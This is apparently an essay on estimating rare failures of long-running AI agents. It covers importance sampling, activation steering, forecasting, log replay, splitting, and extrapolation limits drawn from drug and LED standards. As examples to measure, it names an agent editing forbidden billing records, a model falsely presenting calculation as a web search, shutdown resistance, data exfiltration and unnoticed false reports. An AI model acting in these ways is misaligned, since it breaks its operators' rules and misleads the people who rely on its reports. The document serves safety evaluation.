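Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a random string makes a particular token a model's top prediction for what comes next. They used three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, and several kinds of strings, such as scraps of Python code, that were 21 to 34 tokens long. They chose tokens for which this happens with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. To get reference values, they ran each model on 4.3 billion strings of each kind, but they limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model.

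Two of the methods used importance sampling and searched for strings that raised the token's score. Another, which the paper calls activation extrapolation, instead recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary strings, split each recording into two parts, and recombined parts from different strings as if they were independent. With 65,536 recordings, that gives more than four billion combinations. Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both were more accurate than plain sampling.

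Wu and Hilton still see a use for extrapolation because a search for inputs that cause a rare output can fail completely. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code of fixed length. Nobody can find an input that produces a given code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that the recombining method tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events because the parts it combines aren't really independent. The paper notes that this error might be preferable to an underestimate in a cautious safety test.

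Wu and Hilton study single-token outputs, which are very different from an agent changing billing records. They acknowledge that the behavior people worry about usually involves long stretches of text or interaction with the outside world.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, moved from tokens to whole replies. They made an unsafe version of each model by "steering" it, which meant measuring the average difference in its internal activity between safe and unsafe examples, then adding a multiple of that difference while it wrote. They sampled replies from the unsafe version, had another model judge which were harmful, and weighted each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it.

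The test used 313 harmful requests and five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, always choosing the most likely next token, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Weighted estimates from 1,000 answers mostly agreed with ordinary estimates from 10,000, and the researchers estimated that the method reduced the number of answers needed by a factor of 10 to 20 overall. However, the comparison leaves out requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful, so it provides little evidence about probabilities far below 1 in 10,000, where a tester would need the method most.

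Small changes in the wording of a request could greatly change the estimated chance of a harmful reply. Another model reworded each request 25 times without trying to trick the tested model. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate rose from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700 with the worst rewording. A precise estimate for one wording therefore has limited value unless the tester also knows how users phrase their requests.

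Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns but haven't tested it. It requires a simulated user and multiplies one ratio per turn, so the weights would vary more with each turn, as they do on long drives. Within a reply, the researchers can limit this variation by taking only the first tokens from the unsafe version and the rest from the original, so the later tokens don't change the weight. Feng and colleagues similarly altered only the critical maneuvers. To do the same in a 500-hour run, the tester would have to know which few of the agent's thousands of replies are critical.

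An unsafe version can also fail in different ways from the original agent. Suppose the shop's agent breaks the billing rule mainly by running an old script, while the steered agent edits the records directly and rarely runs the script. The test then produces many violations, all with tiny weights, but misses those caused by the script. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models with long-running agents in mind, warns that an estimate can collapse in this way even when the test finds more failures.

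### Forecasting from hundreds of queries to hundreds of thousands

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used no weights in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measured the chance that each query in a small set produces a bad answer, then extrapolated to estimate the highest such chance in a much larger set. They found that -log(p), where p is the highest chance among n queries, falls roughly as a power of n.

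Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a bad answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The logarithm has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase, the forecast is:

| Number of queries | Highest chance of a bad answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

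A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would probably see nothing wrong, yet with 100,000 queries a bad answer becomes a real possibility.

The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest chances of a bad answer among 100 to 1,000 queries, then checked its forecasts for up to 90,000 queries. In tests on instructions for making dangerous substances, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer among up to 500,000 queries. When they used 1,000 test queries, these forecasts were off by an average factor of about 20, measured on a logarithmic scale. A developer could use forecasts this rough as a warning, but not to certify a 95% survival rate.

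In a second experiment, the researchers tested models for power-seeking, resisting shutdown and copying important data out of the system. The models answered multiple-choice questions with two options rather than acting as agents, and the researchers caution that these answers may not reflect how a model behaves in open-ended situations. They also assumed that the test queries and later queries come from the same source, which wouldn't be true if attackers learn from their failed attempts.

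For an agent, each query would become a scenario, and measuring the agent's chance of failure in each one would take many runs. A hundred scenarios with a hundred 48-hour runs each would cost about $5.4 million at the earlier price. The results could be used to forecast failures over many more 48-hour runs, but not failures later than 48 hours into a run.

### Taking the events from real records

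A developer can reduce the uncertainty about outside events by reusing real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that ChatGPT users had with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would reply badly after release. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

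Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate that OpenAI later measured. But for GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate on average than assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model. It was more accurate than that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of misconduct whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and falsely presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the test environment and the real one. If the environments had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Differences in the mix of conversations, which a vehicle tester would worry about first, mattered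 less.

An agent's environment is harder to reproduce because the agent's tools read and change things outside the conversation. The researchers worked with about 120,000 coding-agent runs by OpenAI employees and had another model simulate the tools. This model could look up the original run, the code as it was then, a collection of past tool replies, and read-only versions of network services. Without these resources, a judge model mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

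The shop's company could build such a test from its own logs. But the test would cover only one request at a time, because Williams and colleagues replay only the last exchange of a conversation, not what follows. They also note that a million conversations are unlikely to contain a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million. For such cases they suggest oversampling dangerous conversations and correcting for the oversampling, which again requires knowing which conversations are dangerous.

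### Splitting a run at its warning signs

With splitting, the tester leaves the agent and the events as they are. Whenever a run reaches a worrying state, the tester saves that state and starts several new runs from it. Parulekar and Liu give the principle, which is to write one small probability as a product of larger ones. With three warning signs A1, A2 and A3, each of which can occur only after the one before, it reads

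P(failure) = P(A1) × P(A2 | A1) × P(A3 | A2) × P(failure | A3)

The bar means "given that". In the shop, A1 could be that a summary drops the rule about billing records, A2 that an error report arrives whose quickest fix would change those records, and A3 that the agent writes this fix. The failure occurs when the agent deploys it. Suppose each of these four stages has a probability of 0.1 given the earlier ones, all within 48 hours, so that one run in 10,000 fails.

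1. Start 500 runs. About 50 lose the rule, and the tester saves each of them at that moment.
2. Start ten copies from each saved state, 500 in all. About 50 get the dangerous error report.
3. Start ten copies from each of those. About 50 write the dangerous repair.
4. Start ten copies from each of those. About 50 put it into service.

The estimate is 50/500 multiplied by itself four times, or 1 in 10,000. If every branch within a stage has the same chance of going on, the relative error is approximately

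√[4 × (1 - 0.1) / (0.1 × 500)] = 0.27

The tester gets an estimate with an error of about 27% from 2,000 partial runs. Ordinary sampling would need about 139,000 complete runs for the same precision, about 14 of which would fail. At the earlier price, the complete runs would cost about $75 million and the partial runs at most $1.1 million.

The advantage grows with rarity, because a failure that is ten times rarer needs one more stage instead of ten times as many runs:

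| Chance of failure | Stages | Partial runs | Error | Ordinary runs for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 1,000 | 19% | 2,750 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 2,000 | 27% | 139,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6 | 3,000 | 33% | 9.3 million |

*SCARCE* (2026) attributes this slow growth in the computation required to the chain of intermediate events. It builds on splitting and subset simulation, a closely related method that structural engineers have long used to estimate how likely a structure is to fail.

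The tester can start the next stage before finishing the current one. Each run splits into ten as soon as it reaches a warning sign, and the copies continue from the same hour. After three splits, each failure counts as a thousandth. Fifty failures from 500 original runs again give an estimate of 1 in 10,000, with the same expected error, and the test fits into 48 hours if there are enough machines.

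### When splitting goes wrong

Splitting needs warning signs that appear on the way to the failure. Parulekar and Liu had an ideal one in a token's score inside the model, which shows at any moment how close the token is to becoming the model's first choice. Uesato and colleagues rejected subset simulation for their agents because they recorded only whether an episode failed. The tester of the shop's agent has to find warning signs in the failure mechanism. If notes are deleted suddenly, as 86 were in AgingBench, and nothing in the record changes beforehand, there is no warning sign to use.

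The method loses its advantage if the sign is poorly chosen. Suppose the tester splits runs whenever the notes grow long, which happens in one run out of ten, but long notes are unrelated to the billing rule. Each branch still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, so 500 branches have only a 5% chance of producing even one failure.

The formula also assumes that every failure passes through all the stages. A persistent customer might talk the agent into changing the records while it still remembers the rule. Such runs never reach A1, so the estimate leaves them out. If this happens in one run out of 2,000, the true failure rate is six times the estimate. If the tester lets all 500 original runs continue to hour 48, whether or not the agent forgets the rule, the tester has a 22% chance of seeing at least one such case.

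Branches from the same state share its history, which can make the error larger than 27%. If, from the second stage on, half of the saved states can't reach the next stage and the other half reach it with a probability of 0.2, the average probability is still 0.1, but the error rises to about 35%. Adding original runs reduces this error much more than adding copies of the same few states.

Evaluators can write the intermediate states by hand instead of waiting for the agent to reach them. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, by Phuong and colleagues (2024), did this to estimate how likely a model is to complete a long dangerous task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines one of its results, for a task with four milestones. Two Gemini models each made ten attempts at each milestone, starting from a prepared state, and each model failed all 40 of its attempts.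 From this, Phuong and colleagues calculated that the chance of completing the whole task was very probably below 1 in 2,700.

A direct test would need about 10,000 failed attempts at the whole task for a comparable bound. But *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cautions that an agent may not reach states like the prepared ones by itself. It also cites a 2024 study by Højmark and colleagues in which milestone estimates could be too low, possibly because whatever gets an agent through one milestone also helps with the next. Estimates of failure rates could also be too low for a similar reason. An agent that has lost the billing rule by itself may have lost other instructions too, so a tester who deletes only that rule from an intact record could underestimate the danger.

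Multiplying results from separate tests can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a second copy of the model reviews each repair before it goes into service and, when tested separately, misses one bad repair in ten. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If the reviewer misses six in ten of the bad repairs made by the first copy, the chance of failure is 6 in 10,000, not the 1 in 10,000 that multiplying gives. Splitting measures this chance correctly as long as the last branches start from states that the agent reached itself and the reviewer takes part in the test.

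The simulated shop has to send events as often as the real one does, and errors in their frequency multiply across stages. If the test makes each of the four stages 20% too likely, the final estimate is about twice the true rate. Each branch also needs its own new events. If some of the real shop's customers remember what the agent told them last week, the tester has to simulate their memory as well as the agent's.

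Splitting reduces the number of runs but doesn't shorten the longest chain of steps. A branch at hour 300 starts from a saved state that takes 300 hours to reach. A tester with 48 hours can therefore use splitting to estimate the rates of failures that are rare within 48 hours, including chance-triggered failures that are as likely in the first two days as in the third week. In that time, the tester can't observe a failure that requires 400 hours of accumulated notes, however many branches they run.

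## How far beyond the tested length a claim may reach

Whichever methods the tester used, the company will want to know what the results mean for hour 500. Makers of drugs and lamps have a similar problem because they can't wait years to see how a new product ages. Their standards allow claims beyond the tested period, but only up to a fixed limit, even when the fitted curve predicts a much longer life.

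### Drug shelf life

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes common technical rules for medicines. The April 2025 draft of its stability testing guideline, Q1, sets these limits for drugs made by chemical synthesis. The "tested period" is the time samples have spent in normal storage.

| Storage and results | Longest claim | Most time beyond the tested period |
|---|---|---|
| Room temperature, no significant change in the accelerated test, and either almost no change at all or a supporting statistical analysis | 2 times the tested period | 12 months |
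| The same, but refrigerated | 1.5 times | 6 months |
| Room temperature, significant change in the accelerated test but not in a milder one, with a supporting analysis | 1.5 times | 6 months |
| Room temperature, significant change in both tests | Generally the tested period | None |
| Refrigerated, significant change in the accelerated test | Generally the tested period | None |

Suppose a tablet loses 0.1% of its active ingredient each month and must keep at least 95% of it. A straight-line projection gives a shelf life of 50 months. After 12 months of testing, the company can claim a shelf life of 24 months. After 24 months of testing, it can claim 36 months, only 1.5 times the tested period, because of the 12-month limit on extrapolation.

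Under these rules, a bad result in the accelerated test reduces or cancels the permitted extrapolation, and a good one permits at most a doubling. The company doesn't multiply the hours in the hot chamber by an acceleration factor. The tester of the shop's agent could likewise use a stress test to rule out longer claims without knowing such a factor.

The draft does allow longer extrapolation if the company justifies it with other modeling methods. It combines and revises six guidances from 1996 to 2004, according to *Q1 Stability Testing of Drug Substances and Drug Products* (2025), a notice from the US drug regulator, FDA. The limit of twice the tested period, and no more than 12 months beyond it, comes from those older guidances. ICH adopted the final guideline in November 2026. RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* reports several changes to the draft, so companies should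 check these limits against the final text.

### Lamp life

An LED usually fades long before it goes dark. TM-21, a method from the Illuminating Engineering Society (IES), fits a curve to the light that the LEDs give off during a test:

light(t) = B × exp(-αt)

B is the fitted starting level, close to 1, and α is the rate of fading. Engineers often define the end of life as L70, the time when the light has fallen to 70% of its initial level.

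A presentation on TM-21 for ENERGY STAR, the US energy label, gives the limits. With at least 20 LEDs, the projection can reach six times the length of the test. With 10 to 19 it can reach 5.5 times, and with fewer than 10 the method doesn't apply. If 20 LEDs lose 2% of their light in 6,000 hours, the curve predicts an L70 of about 106,000 hours, but the manufacturer can claim only that it exceeds 36,000.

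The manufacturer writes this as "L70(6k) > 36,000 hours". The 6k stands for the 6,000 hours of testing, so a buyer can see how much of the claimed life was observed. LEDs Magazine's *The elusive life of LEDs* explains this notation and adds that the method doesn't support projections to temperatures outside the tested range.

The presentation describes an early edition of TM-21. A manufacturer has to take its limits from the current edition, IES's *Projecting Long-Term Luminous, Photon, and Radiant Flux Maintenance of LED Light Sources* (2021). Both editions cover only the light source. Complete lamps have a separate method, IES's *Projecting Long-Term Luminous Flux Maintenance of LED Lamps and Luminaires* (2020). An agent tester should be just as careful not to extend a result for a model to the harness around it.

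### The experience behind these limits

Factors of 2 and 6 look more like cautious conventions than the results of a calculation. They are reasonable because the products change in a regular way. ICH says the active ingredient and breakdown products of a synthetic drug can generally be assumed to change at a constant rate. It makes no such assumption for biological drugs, such as proteins, and doesn't recommend the same decision rules for them.

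Even for synthetic drugs, ICH notes that the data can confirm the trend only within the tested period. A company that claims a longer shelf life must therefore check the extrapolated part by continuing the study after approval, on at least three production batches, until it covers the whole claimed period. The company also adds at least one new batch a year to its stability program.

LED makers have a large body of comparable tests. The U.S. Department of Energy (2020) compared fading rates across many sets of test data from 2015 to 2019, sorted by LED type and temperature. A newly introduced type faded about as slowly as the others, especially at moderate currents and temperatures up to 120 °C. Engineers can use such comparisons to check whether a new design behaves like earlier ones. But the tests can't confirm a sixfold projection unless some of them run for the full projected time.

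### No established multiple for agents

The shop's agent was tested for 48 hours, but the tester needs to make a claim about 500 hours, which is 10.4 times as long. The drug rule would allow a claim of double the tested length, or 96 hours, and the LED rule would allow 288. Neither limit is justified for agents, because both rules assume a regular kind of change that nobody has shown in an agent.

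The multiple that a test can support depends heavily on the Weibull shape. Suppose 609 copies all survive 48 hours, which is enough for the 500-hour claim at a constant hazard. The table shows how long the tester could claim 95% survival, at 95% confidence, for other shapes:

| Weibull shape | Longest claim | Multiple of the tested length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1,367 hours | 28 |
| 1 | 500 hours | 10.4 |
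| 1.5 | 229 hours | 4.8 |
| 2 | 155 hours | 3.2 |
| 3 | 105 hours | 2.2 |

Nobody has established which shape applies to agents, and even the last row assumes that no new failure mechanism starts after hour 48.

METR has the closest thing in agent testing to a limit on extrapolation. It calls time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because only 5 of its 228 tasks would take a person that long. An agent's runs at one task often all succeed or all fail, so a single task can change the success rate among those five by 20 percentage points. The fitted curve still produces estimates at any length, which is how GPT-5.6 Sol could get one of 71 hours.

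METR's 16-hour limit refers to human time, but the same reasoning applies to the hours the shop's agent runs. A claim should stop where the data end, whatever the curve predicts beyond that point. The multiple for the shop's agent is therefore 1, and any figure for a time after hour 48 is a projection that should be stated with its assumptions.

To justify a claim about a larger multiple of the tested length, testers would need a record of predictions that longer runs later confirmed. *EdgeBench* comes closest, but its curve predicted best scores, not failures, and extrapolated only from hour 6.5 to hour 12, a multiple of 1.8.

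Suppose the company uses the first 48 hours of each new configuration's runs to predict survival at hour 96, then lets the runs continue to check the prediction. If the prediction holds for all of the first 59 configurations, the company can be 95% confident that it holds for at least 95% of similar ones. With a new configuration every two weeks, collecting this evidence would take more than two years, and it would justify claims about only twice the tested length. The next model would also have to be similar to the earlier ones, which is doubtful because changing the model can reverse the effect of a memory system.

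### A model statement

Suppose the tester runs 50 copies for 48 hours and none fails. The statement could read:

> Fifty copies of the shop's agent each ran for 48 hours of wall time from a clean start, with 40 error reports a day. None had a competence or conduct failure as defined in the written claim. At 95% confidence, at least 94% of such runs survive 48 hours. Extrapolated to 500 hours, the chance of failure could be as high as 46% if the hazard is constant, or 87% if it rises with a Weibull shape of 1.5. The test therefore does not support the target of 95% survival over 500 hours. The result applies only to the versions of the model, prompt, harness, tools, memory settings and permissions in the attached list. It expires after 60 days, or sooner if any of them changes.

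The 46% comes from the total running time, which is 2,400 hours for fifty copies run for 48 hours each. With a constant hazard r, the chance that no copy fails in that time is exp(-2,400r), which is 5% when r is 0.00125 per hour. A higher hazard would make a clean result less likely, so 0.00125 is the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that limit, the chance that a copy fails within 500 hours is 1 - exp(-500 × 0.00125), or 46%.

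This is the worst case that the test leaves open, and the agent may be much better. An agent with only a 1% chance of failing in 500 hours would pass the same test 95% of the time, but passing doesn't distinguish it from the worst case. If the hazard is constant, the 50 clean runs support a claim of only 41 hours at the company's target of 95% survival. That is shorter than the 48-hour test, because a 48-hour claim needs 59 clean runs.

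The statement has to include the 46%, because a reader who sees only "50 runs, no failures" could easily think the agent has been proven reliable.

### When the evidence expires

A drug company can confirm its claim later because the tablet's formula stays the same. A developer may change an agent every two weeks, before any run has reached hour 500. Pan and colleagues say that whoever changes a prompt, policy, model, tool, skill or workflow must document the change and retest the affected parts.

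Each kind of change can alter the hazard in its own way:

| Change | How the old result could become wrong |
|---|---|
| Model | The new model writes shorter summaries and drops the rule about billing records |
| Prompt | A new instruction to work faster conflicts with an instruction to test every repair |
| Tools | An updated search returns old discount codes first |
| Memory | The harness starts deleting notes at 50,000 tokens instead of 100,000 |
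| Permissions | A new credential lets the agent reach records that it could not reach before |

Some of these changes would help the agent, and most would probably do no harm, but the tester can't know which until someone repeats the test. Retesting only the part that changed could miss problems, because on a long run the parts affect one another through the agent's record. For example, a new tool that returns longer replies leads to more compactions, any of which could drop an instruction unrelated to the tool.

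The agent's notes also change during every run, but that doesn't invalidate the test, since the tested copies wrote notes too. An agent that can rewrite its own prompt, tools or model weights and keep the changes is a different case. Pan and colleagues would treat each such update as a repair, give it its own version number and test again. If an agent updates itself every day, a 500-hour claim would cover about 20 versions that didn't exist when the test ended.

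The fixed expiry date allows for changes that nobody reports. A model provider may change the service but keep its name, or the shop's customers may start asking for different things.

### Field records that could test the extrapolation

The company can learn what happens after hour 48 from agents in actual use, provided it records how long each one ran. Suppose it has records of 200 runs with the same configuration. Some failed. Others ended early because a shop closed or someone stopped the run for an unrelated reason, but they still count for the hours they lasted.

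| Hours since the start of the run | Run-hours in this period | Failures | Failures per 1,000 run-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 48 | 9,000 | 9 | 1.0 |
| 48 to 168 | 16,000 | 16 | 1.0 |
| 168 to 336 | 12,000 | 12 | 1.0 |
| 336 to 500 | 4,000 | 12 | 3.0 |

The hazard, measured in failures per run-hour, has tripled, but the failure counts alone don't show this because the last period has fewer failures than the second. If the hazard were constant, the company would expect 4 failures in the last period and would see 12 or more only about once in a thousand times. Differences between easy and hard shops can't explain the increase either, because they make a pooled hazard fall.

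That calculation treats the failures as independent, which they may not be. Pan and colleagues found that the rate at which Waymo's self-driving cars dropped out of autonomous mode seemed to fall by about 2% a month. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would, and after allowing for this, they found that the fall could have been due to chance. If one outage at the model provider caused eight of the 12 late failures, the company would have learned about the outage and very little about aging.

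Field records also leave out failures that nobody notices. The car data count exits from autonomous mode, so they omit dangerous driving when nobody took over. The shop's records would omit a false report that everyone believed, unless someone checked a sample of runs in full.

No public collection yet allows this kind of analysis for agents. DR-AIR has no data on language-model agents, and Pan and colleagues consider a registry of agent incidents useful for finding similar cases but not for estimating failure rates. They call for a field repository that links each failure to the system's exposure, in task-hours or tool calls, and to its environment, software versions, tools, memory, policy settings, connections to other agents and reasoning traces. To support a 500-hour claim, the repository would also have to record how far into the run each failure occurred and the hours of all the runs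 that didn't fail.

A company with 40 shops could collect much of this itself. If it kept one configuration unchanged for six weeks, each shop could complete two 500-hour runs, for a total of 80. The original claim would have needed only 59 runs, all without a failure. Pan and colleagues advise blocking irreversible actions until field use has shown that the controls work. If the company followed that advice, the first 80 runs would be evidence about an agent that has to ask before it deletes anything, and the company would need new runs before removing that restriction.
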